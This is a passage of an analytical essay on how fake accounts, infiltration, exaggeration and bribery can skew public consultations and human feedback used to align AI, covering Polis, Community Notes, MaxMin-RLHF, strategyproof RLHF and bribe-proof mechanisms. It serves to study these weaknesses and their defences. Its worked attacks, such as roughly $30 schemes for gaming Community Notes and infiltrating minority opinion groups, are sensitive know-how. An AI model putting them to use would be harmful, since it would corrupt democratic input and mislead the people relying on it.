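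For an AI system, the status quo would usually be the developer's current policy. Higher suspicion of fraud would make that policy harder for the public to change, and the developer often estimates the level of fraud itself. An estimate based on the share of fake accounts may also understate the share of fake votes, because genuine users often abstain and fake accounts need not. If 10% of accounts are fake and all of them vote, while half of the genuine users abstain, about 18% of the votes are fake.

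### Identity checks

Identity checks can limit each person to one account, but *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* reports that most research platforms do little checking. Checks also can't make people answer for themselves. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific, which advertises ID-checked participants. In that study, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but others may have been consulting a chatbot.

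People can also sell verified accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts offering MTurk worker identities for sale, and networks of people who share ways to get into surveys for the money. Identity checks also rely on voters being impossible to duplicate, which would no longer be true if copies of digital minds could vote.

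Identity checks affect honest participants too. People may be less frank about religion, sex or politics if a platform can link their answers to their passport, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that visitors to Arena may behave differently once they have to log in. Checks also exclude people who lack the right documents or a phone. Informal screening can be worse for minorities. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* lists signs of fake participation, including similar internet addresses and an unusually large number of people who say they belong to highly underrepresented groups. A consultation that had worked hard to reach such a group could show the second sign.

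### Random selection

An organiser can instead draw names or addresses at random from a list of the population and invite only those people. Opening a thousand accounts then achieves nothing, because none of them is invited. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes AI as a much greater threat to surveys that anyone can join than to those that identify participants in advance, and as almost no threat to face-to-face interviews. Westwood likewise expects polls based on random addresses to be largely safe. Holding the draw in public would also stop the organiser from hand-picking participants.

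But many of the people invited will decline. If those who accept hold different views from those who decline, the panel is no longer representative, and the organiser has to decide how to replace the missing people or reweight the responses of those who took part. The organiser then regains some of the discretion that the draw was meant to remove. Paying participants and covering their travel and childcare would help, but it would raise the cost per person.

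Scale is another obstacle. A few hundred randomly chosen people can discuss principles, but the reward data for InstructGPT covered some 33,000 prompts. At 30 prompts a day, one person would need 1,100 days to rank all the responses. A developer could have a random panel write the rules and hired annotators apply them, but it would then have to check that the annotators followed the rules.

A small panel is also easier to bribe. Xia's square-root result implies that fewer votes can swing a close decision in a smaller electorate. Keeping the members' names secret until they have voted makes them harder to approach, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the organiser drew them at random.

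## Do schemes that require agreement across groups resist better?

An organiser who can't keep fake participants out can try to reduce their influence. One way, which researchers call bridging, is to favour options supported by people who usually disagree. Extra votes on one side then achieve little, so an attacker has to fake support on both sides.

### How Polis scores a statement

Polis, the platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, sorts participants into opinion groups according to their votes. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *The Structure of Bridging*. The software fills the gaps in the table of votes, turns each person's votes into a point on a plane, and looks for clusters of points. It then multiplies the groups' rates of agreement with a statement:

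$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Here *p*₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, and so on. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that even one small group can keep a statement's score low if the group is united against it.

Suppose 90% of a 950-person majority and 20% of a 50-person minority agree with a statement. The score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, although 86.5% of all participants agree. If an attacker adds 50 fake supporters who otherwise vote like the majority, the majority's agreement rate rises to 90.5%, but the score only to 0.181. Even a million such accounts could not lift the score above 0.20.

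If the 50 fakes join the minority instead, its agreement rate rises from 20% to 60% (60 of 100 members), and the score triples to 0.54. Overall agreement rises only from 86.5% to 87.1%, so anyone watching the total would notice almost no change. The attack takes as many fakes as the minority has real members, however large the majority is.

Infiltrators can also block a statement. If 90% of each group agrees with it, the score is 0.81. If fifty infiltrators then join the minority and disagree, the minority's agreement rate falls to 45% and the score to 0.41, while overall agreement falls only to 85.7%.

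These figures ignore the smoothing in Polis, which adds one to the number of agreeing votes and two to the total, because it hardly matters in groups of this size. The infiltrators must also vote like the minority on other statements first, or the software will not place them in that group. Participants may see full or partial results while a conversation is still running, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology*. Seeing those results would help an attacker learn what to imitate.

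Apparently no one has published a test in which attackers tried to infiltrate Polis's opinion groups. The arithmetic shows what infiltrators could do once inside a group, but not how many conversations they would need to get in or how often the clustering would separate them from the real minority.

### Whoever draws the groups

An organiser can change the result here without any fake accounts by choosing how to divide the voters, which is called control by partition. Suppose 70% of each group in the same 1,000 people supports a second statement. When people are grouped by opinion, the second statement wins with 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 against the first statement's 0.18. If the organiser groups them by age instead, and each statement is equally popular with young and old, the first statement wins with 0.865 × 0.865 = 0.75 against 0.49.

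No neutral method can determine which grouping is right. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* states that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups, and that an organiser could even define them by responses to a few hand-picked statements.

The organiser can also decide who sees a statement. The smoothing treats a group that has not voted on a statement as agreeing at a rate of 50%, so keeping the first statement away from the hostile minority would raise its score from 0.18 to about 0.45.

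Remesh, another consultation platform, usually relies on groups named in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project, and scores a statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. An infiltrator then has to pass as a member of a group rather than just vote like one. However, this approach requires the organiser to name the groups.

Blair and colleagues object to relying on any single partition. They propose scoring a statement on many partitions and averaging the scores. Each partition separates people who agree with one of the other statements from people who disagree with it. In their experiments, this gave more stable results than Polis's method when many votes were missing.

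It also makes the partition depend on the list of statements. Suppose ten other statements each divide the participants in two, and a statement's score on each division is the lower of the two sides' rates. The first statement scores 0.20 on one division and 0.865 on the other nine, an average of about 0.80, so it beats a second statement that scores 0.70 on all ten. If someone submits ten copies of the statement that produced the 0.20 division, the first statement's average falls to about 0.50 and the second wins. To prevent this, an organiser would have to merge duplicates before scoring, which again means using discretion over which statements count as duplicates.

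### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from viewpoint

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, applies bridging without explicit groups. Contributors write short notes on misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

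The first term is the average rating, and *i_u* is the user's general generosity. The numbers *f_u* and *f_n* place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The remaining term, *i_n*, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. X's core algorithm publishes a note only if *i_n* is at least 0.40 and *f_n* is between −0.5 and 0.5 (Laprevotte 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). The note must also pass several other checks.

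One-sided support fails because the fit attributes much of it to viewpoint. The algorithm penalises large values of *i_n* five times as heavily as large values of *f_n*. Suppose that everyone who rates a note has a viewpoint of 0.5 and average generosity, and that they all call the note helpful. If the average rating μ is 0.17, helpfulness and shared viewpoint must account for the remaining 0.83. With many such ratings, the penalty is smallest when helpfulness (*i_n*) contributes 0.37 and shared viewpoint (0.5 × *f_n*) contributes 0.46. More raters with the same viewpoint cannot raise *i_n* above 0.37, and *f_n* would be 0.92, far outside the permitted range.

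### Ten accounts that pretend to disagree

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) showed how to fake agreement across the scale. Four of them work on Community Notes at X, which publishes its code and releases its ratings after two days. A user's position on the scale depends only on past ratings, so an attacker can choose each account's position. The attacker's accounts first rate old notes as people with various viewpoints would, then all rate the target note as helpful.

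To test the first step, they trained a small neural network to predict a note's position and helpfulness from its text. They then simulated 100 accounts, each rating 100 randomly chosen notes. The accounts ended up with viewpoints ranging from −0.4 to 0.4, varied enough to look like a diverse public.

The second step was to calculate how many extra ratings would push recent notes over the 0.40 threshold. Among notes with below-median helpfulness scores, fewer than ten ratings were enough for 7.0% if the attacker's accounts stayed within that range, and for 10.7% if they could take any position from −1 to 1. Among all notes below the threshold, the figures were 27.2% and 31.6%. No note with a score low enough to count as unhelpful could be promoted this way.

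Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30.50. That covers phone numbers for ten accounts, at $3 each per month, and about five cents' worth of time per rating. The estimate leaves out X's other defences and the honest users who would rate the note once it appeared. The study used historical data and did not manipulate the live site.

They also found that rating a note as unhelpful can raise its score. With the users' positions fixed, the algorithm in effect fits a line to the ratings, plotted against viewpoint, and uses the line's height at zero as the note's score. If users at −0.5 all rate a note as helpful and one user at −1 rates it as unhelpful, the line tilts upwards and the score rises. Laprevotte shows that some supportive ratings lower a note's score, so a contributor who likes a note near the threshold can cause its removal by rating it honestly.

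### Suppressing a note is easier

Laprevotte simulated attacks on 10,000 unpublished notes and 10,000 published ones, using a reconstruction of X's core algorithm. The attacker's accounts already had a rating history. The table also shows results with a proposed rule that works alongside the core algorithm to publish additional notes.

| Accounts, at most | Notes promoted, core | Notes promoted, with new rule | Notes suppressed, core | Notes suppressed, with new rule |
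|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 48.0% | 82.9% | 78.7% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

A single account could suppress almost a quarter of the published notes under the core algorithm. One likely reason is that the median helpfulness score of published notes was just above the threshold, at 0.416 in another version of the reconstruction. The reconstruction passed only about 60% of the notes that X's core algorithm had published, so the exact percentages may not hold on the live site.

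The proposed rule publishes a note if its evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five previously published notes. The measures include support, opposition and the number of raters on each side of the viewpoint scale. The note must also still qualify after one more opposing rating of maximum strength. This builds in a small margin of victory, but the guarantee assumes that the raters' estimated positions stay fixed, so it doesn't cover accounts that shape their positions in advance.

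The rule made suppression harder mainly when the attacker had few accounts, and it made promotion easier. Laprevotte found that a further safety margin against fake support reduced the promotion problem but cut the number of additional notes from 35,945 to 19,927. An organiser has to decide whether it is worse to lose good notes or to let planted ones through, since making it easier for good notes to pass also helps planted ones.

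Censoring a whole political side takes many more people. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters marked down every helpful note with a particular political leaning. When they made up about 20% of all raters, none of the helpful notes with that leaning appeared, while the other side's notes were hardly affected.

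Bad raters making up between 5% and 19% of all raters could suppress nine-tenths of the notes they targeted, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes those honest raters chose to rate. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters at the time, so even 5% would be some 58,000 people. When bad raters marked down helpful notes from both sides, a share of only about 12% was enough to stop all of those notes. X filters out people whose ratings often disagree with the final decisions, but above that share the bad raters changed the decisions, so the filter stopped catching them.

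### Defences and AI note writers

X already looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. The second check does little against an attacker who has deliberately spread accounts across the scale. Selvam and colleagues therefore helped X deploy a version of random selection. X asks a random sample of contributors to rate a note, and blocks publication if the score from their ratings differs too much from the score based on all ratings. If X sampled 1% of accounts, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the estimated cost from $30 to around $3,000 per note.

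As another defence, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, estimate how closely each person's ratings follow the notes' helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and give less influence to people whose ratings follow it less closely. On real ratings with simulated attacks added, this substantially reduced the shift in the targeted notes' scores. They describe it as protection against naive attacks. The accounts in *Gaming Consensus* would probably keep their influence, because they build their history by rating old notes as an attentive user with their supposed viewpoint would.

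Since July 2025, X has also allowed outside developers to submit notes written by AI, which people then rate like any others. In election terms, AI writers add options without changing the electorate. Truong and colleagues suggest that AI writers might make coordinated attacks easier, but none of these simulations measured their effect. An attacker could plausibly generate hundreds of misleading notes with an AI writer, then use the text-based predictor from *Gaming Consensus* to submit only those likely to start close to the threshold.

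Evidence from the live site is also thin. Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating, and Laprevotte cites research showing that contributors disproportionately rate content they disagree with. Neither shows coordination, because partisans acting alone could produce the same pattern.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), brings groups into the training of language models. The developer chooses a number of groups and starts with one reward function for each. An algorithm assigns every annotator to the reward function that best predicts their choices, refits each function to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. The language model is then trained to solve

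$$\max_\pi \min_u F_u(\pi)$$

where *F_u*(π) is the average reward that model π earns from group *u*. At each step, training improves the model for whichever group is currently worst off, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate annotators with conflicting tastes. After four rounds, the algorithm had correctly sorted 60 annotators into two groups. On one dataset, the resulting model's answers beat those of the starting model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Ordinary RLHF on data where the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one had win rates of 55% and 45%.

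Adding annotators who share the majority's tastes does not increase the majority's weight, because each group has one reward function regardless of its size. But infiltration should work much as it does in Polis. Suppose 60 hired annotators copy a minority of 50 on most comparisons and favour one company's product on the rest. They outnumber the real members, so the group's reward function comes to favour the product. Whenever that group is the worst off, training uses only this reward function, so the other 950 annotators have no influence. The experiments included no dishonest annotators, but other researchers have proved that the method is not strategyproof.

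The developer has less visible control through the zero point of each group's reward scale, which annotators' comparisons do not fix because they reveal only differences between rewards. Suppose the majority's reward is 1 for policy A and 0 for policy B, while the minority's is the reverse. Without the penalty, the best compromise is to follow each policy half the time. Subtracting 0.5 from both of the minority's rewards leaves its preferences unchanged but makes it look worse off, so the model follows B 75% of the time. To avoid this, the developer must choose a common zero point, but the comparisons cannot show which choice is right.

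### AI-mediated deliberation

In the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model drafts statements that a group of people with different opinions might accept. A second model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. Participants then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and that the statements took account of dissenting views.

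Participants in such a process can misrepresent their opinions, and no published adversarial test appears to have measured how much they would gain. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the system's robustness "not fully tested" and notes that the system relies on sincere input. An extreme opinion might pull a statement further than a moderate one, although the round of criticism gives others a chance to object. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) says the system's complexity makes the effects of strategic behaviour hard to predict, and calls for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

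As a first test, researchers could tell one participant in each group to exaggerate, then measure how far the final statement moves towards that person's real opinion. They could repeat this with several participants who coordinate, since the system may treat a faction whose members all invent the same objection as a minority it should satisfy.

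## Can a scheme make honesty the best strategy, and would that stop bribery?

A well-chosen rule for combining people's answers can make exaggeration pointless. Suppose five people rate how cautious a model should be on a scale from 1 to 10, and answer 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The mean and the median are both 5. If the person who wants 9 says 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.2, which is closer to what that person wants, but the median stays at 5. Annotators who judge responses have many more ways to exaggerate than people who name a single number, so a strategyproof version of RLHF is much harder to design.

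### Exaggerating about something nobody values

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that only the annotator knows the weights. Each annotator judges a fixed set of comparisons, and the developer wants the model with the highest average reward across annotators. A dishonest annotator picks false weights and answers every comparison as someone with those weights would.

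Annotators can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently, because more consistent choices imply a stronger preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. Someone who picks the more formal response 95% of the time appears to care more about formality than someone who picks it 60% of the time.

One exaggerating annotator can ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose ten annotators care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, while an eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product, with a weight of 1. The model can give one of two responses:

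| Response | Accuracy | Product mentions | Emoji |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

If everyone is honest, A is worth 0.99 in total and B only 0.1. If the eleventh annotator instead pretends to care only about emoji, again with a weight of 1, B appears to be worth 0.995 and beats A, although nobody cares about emoji. The true total falls by 90%. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this construction to prove that one liar can push the true total almost to zero under a method that adds up the annotators' fitted rewards.

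The lie works only because the other ten have mild preferences. If each gave accuracy a weight of 0.2, A would be worth 1.98, and the liar would need a weight above the maximum of 1 to outweigh it.

MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for whoever is worst off, rewards a different lie. Suppose one annotator gets 0.5 from the first response and 0.75 from the second, while another annotator gets 0.5 and 0.375. The method picks the first response because its lowest value is higher. If the first annotator pretends to dislike something in that response, and so appears to get nothing from it, the method switches to the second response, which that annotator prefers.

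### Why guaranteed honesty can cost almost everything

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable total value, where *k* is the number of annotators. With 40 annotators, the limit is 2.5%, and collecting more comparisons does not raise it.

The proof turns an election into a training problem by giving every option its own feature, so annotators can rank the options in any order. A strategyproof training method then acts as a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either follow a dictator or choose between at most two fixed options.

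Both kinds of rule can do very badly. Suppose the dictator values one option at 1 and a second at 0.99, while the other 39 annotators value the first at almost nothing and the second at 1. The dictator picks the first option, which is worth about 1 in total, although the second is worth 39.99. A rule limited to two options does badly whenever everyone finds both nearly worthless.

Choosing by lottery does not raise the limit. Suppose each of the 40 annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others, but all of them value the same compromise at 0.99. Random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, for a total value of about 1, while the compromise would total 39.6. A later theorem by Gibbard implies that any strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options. If there are enough possible compromises, the two-option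 rules will hardly ever pick the right one.

Random dictatorship achieves the 1/*k* guarantee if nobody assigns a negative value to any option. Each annotator has a 1/*k* chance of getting their favourite, which is worth at least as much to them as the option with the highest total. Adding this up over all annotators gives at least 1/*k* of that total.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem to get a better result. Their pessimistic median method fits a separate reward function to each annotator's comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. If five annotators give formality weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1, and the annotator at −2 can't lower it by answering as if their weight were −100. Because the fitted weights are uncertain, the method considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with each annotator's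 answers, then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians.

The method requires that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The best model then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. In effect, each annotator votes on whether there should be more or less of each feature.

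If features compete, lying can pay again. Suppose a length limit forces the model to include either details or examples, and three annotators give them these weights:

| Annotator | Details | Examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 20 | 22 |
| Second | 40 | 10 |
| Third | 10 | 15 |
| Median | 20 | 15 |

The model includes details, although the first annotator slightly prefers examples. If she claims to give details a weight of 0, the median for details falls to 10 and the model includes examples instead. Real responses involve many such trade-offs, so this assumption is a serious restriction.

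Even when the assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because an error in the fitted weights can change the sign of a median. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per annotator, the most anyone can gain by lying is of order √(*d*/*n*), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well that annotator's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. The value lost compared with the best model is at most of order

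$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

with a similar factor on the second term. If the number of annotators doubles, each must judge four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

These bounds are useful only when there are few features. In the HH-RLHF example, 40 annotators each judge about 4,000 comparisons. With the 3,072 features of Phi-3.5-mini, the second term is about 35 before the other factors are applied, which is too large to guarantee anything. With ten features, it would be about 2, and the √(*d*/*n*) in the limit on gains from lying would be 0.05.

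The first term also relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of annotators grows. This is reasonable if opinions are roughly symmetric, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60% of annotators give formality a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4. The mean is 1 and the median is −1, however many annotators there are. The method would then train an informal model, although a formal one has the higher average value.

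### Offering each person a menu

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, which Wojtowicz and colleagues published in August 2026, leaves aside the problem of estimating preferences and asks how to combine them once they are known. It also treats rewards as weighted sums of features. Each question that the model will face has two possible responses, whose features differ by a list of numbers *d*. If the model gives the first response with probability *p*, its impact vector is the average over all questions:

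$$\psi=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(p-\tfrac12\right)d\right]$$

A person's gain compared with a model that chooses by coin toss is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. Suppose there is one question, and the first response is 2 points more accurate but 1 point less concise than the second. A model that gives the first response 80% of the time has an impact of (0.6, −0.3). Someone who weights both features at 1 gains 0.3, while someone who weights accuracy at 1 and concision at 3 loses 0.3.

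The impact vector is enough to calculate how well each person does. The set of achievable impacts is convex, so any mixture of two achievable impacts can be achieved or approximated as closely as desired. This makes it possible to use older results about strategyproof rules.

One of these results describes every strategyproof scheme as a set of menus. Each person gets a menu of outcomes that depends only on what the others report, and the scheme selects that person's favourite. For example, if four people's ratings of caution are 2, 3, 5 and 6, the fifth person can move the median anywhere from 3 to 5. If that person wants 9, their favourite on this menu is 5, and they get it by answering honestly. Under the mean, their menu runs from 3.4 to 5.2, but an honest answer produces 5 instead of their favourite, 5.2.

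Wojtowicz and colleagues identify a family of such schemes in which people vote separately on each question. The developer asks only which response each person prefers, and can use any rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always decides the question. Nobody can exaggerate, because the votes don't record how strongly people feel. People also can't sacrifice one question to win another, because each vote affects only its own question.

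This family includes majority voting on each question and answering each question as a randomly chosen person would. The second method gives everyone the same average gain as random dictatorship. A single model can match that average gain for every person, exactly or as closely as desired, so the developer does not have to run the lottery for every user. That model need not match the lottery's probabilities on each individual question.

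Ordinary RLHF is closely related to a lottery among annotators. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if the training questions match those in deployment, a model that follows the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities has the same average impact as copying a randomly chosen annotator on each question. But annotators can still gain by exaggerating if their honest choices are partly random. Suppose one of 40 annotators would honestly pick a response 73% of the time. If that annotator always picks it instead, the lottery's chance of giving that response rises by about 0.7 percentage points. Exaggerating more always gains the annotator a little more, so no level of exaggeration is optimal.

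This result assumes that the deployed model chooses between responses at random. If training pushes the model to give only the highest-scoring response, Borda again creates incentives to lie.

### What the lottery costs

Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices to estimate how much value random dictatorship loses compared with the best model for the group. They measured value as the improvement over a coin toss.

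| Decisions | Value lost | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Which chatbot response is better | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Who receives donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Whom a driverless car should spare | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss was larger where people disagreed more, because a random dictator is then more likely to belong to the minority. The driverless-car figure deserves the least confidence because, in a separate check, the fitted preferences predicted only 60% of the choices the researchers had held back, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The fitted preferences for kidneys predicted 88%.

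Measuring losses relative to a coin toss makes them look larger. In the 60–40 vote between policies A and B, choosing A satisfies 60 people, and a coin toss satisfies 50 on average. Random dictatorship satisfies 52 on average, which is 13% fewer than choosing A, but it loses 80% of A's improvement over a coin toss.

The choice of baseline also explains why Wojtowicz and colleagues find no limit to the possible loss, although random dictatorship guarantees 1/*k* of the best total when values cannot be negative. Suppose 99 people value A at 1 and B at 0, while one person values B at 200 and A at 0. Choosing B gives a total of 200, while random dictatorship averages about 100 and a coin toss averages 149.5. Random dictatorship achieves half of the best total but does worse than a coin toss, because 99% of the time it chooses A, which the majority only weakly prefers.

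### Paying for honest answers

A scheme can also use payments. In what economists call Clarke-Groves mechanisms, each participant pays for the loss that their report causes the others. Suppose three companies want to influence a chatbot's advertising. Two of them would gain $3 and $4 from policy A, and the third would gain $5 from policy B. A wins by $7 to $5. Without the $4 company, B would have won by $5 to $3, so that company pays $2. It would pay the same if it claimed $100, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

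Several researchers have adapted such payments to language models. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) lists schemes for training on several people's reward functions and for combining advertisers' preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. A developer could plausibly charge companies for influence over advertisements, but it is less clear how it could charge members of the public for influence over a model's values.

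A developer could instead train a neural network to act as the scheme and penalise it whenever participants would gain by lying. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, this can fail because the training has to search for lies that help participants and may miss the ones that help most. The network would then seem to reward honesty, even though a more thorough search would find lies that work better.

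Hao and Duan propose rewarding accuracy with influence. Each worker compares two responses, for example about whether a road is congested, and reports the probability that one of them is correct. The platform takes a weighted average of the reports. Once the truth is known, it reduces each worker's weight in proportion to the squared error of their report. A worker who thinks the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 from an honest report and 0.30 from claiming certainty, so they expect to keep the most influence by reporting honestly.

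They proved that the platform's total error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The average excess per round therefore shrinks towards zero. With 50 workers, it is at most 0.13 after 1,000 rounds and 0.013 after 100,000.

The method requires a truth that someone can check later, and disagreements about values don't have one. It also assumes that workers want influence or pay, not a particular result. The method could help a briber, because it concentrates influence. In the experiments, the most accurate worker's share of influence rose above 90% when everyone gave feedback, so bribing that one person could be enough.

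### Honest rules and bought votes

An outsider can still pay people to lie under a strategyproof rule. The rule gives each participant the best item on their menu for their true preferences, but the payment makes another item more attractive.

In the caution ratings, an outsider who wants a higher result could pay the person who answered 2 to report 10, and then pay the person who answered 3 to do the same:

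| Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 | 5.0 | 5 |
| **10**, 3, 5, 6, 9 | 6.6 | 6 |
| **10**, **10**, 5, 6, 9 | 8.0 | 9 |

The median moves less than the mean after one bribe but more after two, so a strategyproof rule is not always harder to bribe. In a large group whose answers cluster around the middle, a few bribes usually move the median only a little. But someone who buys more than half the votes can set the median to any value, while the honest votes still limit how far the mean moves.

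Under random dictatorship with *n* voters, each bribe buys a 1/*n* chance of dictating the result. In the 60–40 vote, 11 bribes raise B's chance of winning from 40% to 51%, whereas under majority vote they make B certain to win. A few bribes can't guarantee a win in a close race, but a large lead doesn't make bribery useless, because even the first bribe has some effect.

Random dictatorship also lowers the price a briber would pay for each vote. Suppose B's victory is worth $10,000 to a company. With 100 voters, each bribe adds one percentage point to B's chance of winning, so it is worth $100 to the company. Under majority vote, the company needs 11 votes and could pay up to $909 for each. Even if all 100 voters supported A, it would need only 51 votes and could pay up to $196 for each. If every voter asked for $150, the company would have no reason to bribe anyone under random dictatorship,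 but under majority vote it could profitably buy the votes it needed.

### Bribes between participants

Participants can also bribe one another. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) gives an example from a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is the best strategy for each bidder acting alone. If two bidders value an item at $10 and $9, the first wins it for $9. But if the first pays the second to bid only $1, the price falls to $1 and they can share the $8 saved.

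Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, asked which rules prevent such deals. A rule is bribe-proof if no participant can gain by lying, and no participant can pay another to lie in a way that leaves both better off. Schummer proved that under broad conditions, only a rule that ignores everyone's reports is bribe-proof. The conditions are:

- Participants can pay each other, and each person's total benefit is the value of the outcome plus money.
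- Any set of values a participant might have can change gradually into any other. If there are infinitely many outcomes, this change must also be smooth.
- The range of possible values is rich enough in a further technical sense. Without this condition, a rule may respond to people's reports, but a change in one person's report can't make anyone else better or worse off.

The reason is that a person who is almost indifferent is cheap to bribe. Suppose Maria's report decides between A and B, and she prefers A by only one cent. Anyone who prefers B by more than a cent can pay her to switch, and both will gain. A rule can prevent every such deal only if nobody else cares which way Maria's report goes. Mizukami's *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (2003) later reached the same conclusion under weaker conditions.

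The theorem need not apply to the median when people's possible values are more limited. In Schummer's example, any point on a scale can win, and everyone loses the same amount, say $1, for each point between the result and their ideal. In the caution ratings, raising the median from 5 to 6 is worth $1 to the person who wants 9. But the people who want 5 and 2 would each lose $1, so neither would accept a bribe small enough to leave the buyer better off.

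This protection is easily lost. If only whole numbers can win, a median voter whose ideal is 5.4 loses just 20 cents when the result moves from 5 to 6, so the person who wants 9 can profitably bribe them. Bribery can also be profitable on a continuous scale if some people care more about each point than others do. An outsider who gains $1,000 per point can afford a bribe even when nobody in the group can.

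The theorem means that an AI developer cannot, in general, prevent all bribery through the choice of rule alone. Any rule that responds to people's values in the usual way allows some profitable bribe, at least if the people can find each other and trust each other to keep the deal. Uncertainty about other people's values does not always prevent bribery. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* finds that simple bribes can lead to collusion even when bidders do not know how much the others value the item.

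### Outbidding a briber

A developer can also make bribery unprofitable by paying for accuracy. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) calculates the budget this takes. In its example, a city asks experts how likely a severe storm is and uses the average forecast to decide how much to spend on flood barriers. A construction company wants the city to spend more, so it offers the experts a share of the spending.

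The city pays the experts according to how accurate their forecasts turn out to be. Apart from constant factors, and for a certain family of decision rules, its budget β is large enough to prevent bribes when

$$\frac{\beta}{v}\gtrsim\frac{\ell^2}{n}$$

Here *v* is the company's gain from each dollar the city spends, ℓ is how strongly spending responds to the average forecast, and *n* is the number of experts. The city needs four times the budget if spending responds twice as strongly, and half the budget if there are twice as many experts.

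The company has to pay a share of all the spending, including what the city would have spent anyway. If the experts lose enough by being inaccurate, a bribe raises spending too little to cover this cost. A briber who could pay only for the increase might be harder to deter.

Wüthrich and colleagues proved that no finite budget can always keep experts who have a stake in the decision from distorting it. A tiny lie barely reduces a forecast's accuracy, so an expert who owns land near the barriers will still skew it slightly.

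The method could help with annotation tasks that have checkable answers, such as whether a piece of code works. But if a developer asks whether a model should help with a legal but dangerous hobby, there is no later event to score the answer against.

### Why secret ballots weaken bribery

Schummer's definition assumes that the briber pays as promised and the bribed person lies as promised. A secret ballot undermines the second assumption, because voters who can't prove how they voted can take the money and vote honestly. A briber who expects this has little reason to pay.

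A secret ballot prevents bribery only if voters can't prove how they voted, even if they want to. A voter who can show a photograph of a marked ballot can sell the vote, even if officials keep it confidential. A polling booth makes this harder because the voter is alone and leaves without a receipt.

Secrecy does not stop every bribe. The construction company in the flood example ties its payments to the city's decision, which is public, so it never needs to see the forecasts. A briber could do the same in the 60–40 vote. If B's victory would cost each supporter of A $10, the briber could promise 11 of them $11 each if B wins. They would then prefer B, and a strategyproof rule would make voting for B their best strategy. However, a single vote rarely decides a large election, so even a little satisfaction from voting honestly could outweigh the promise.

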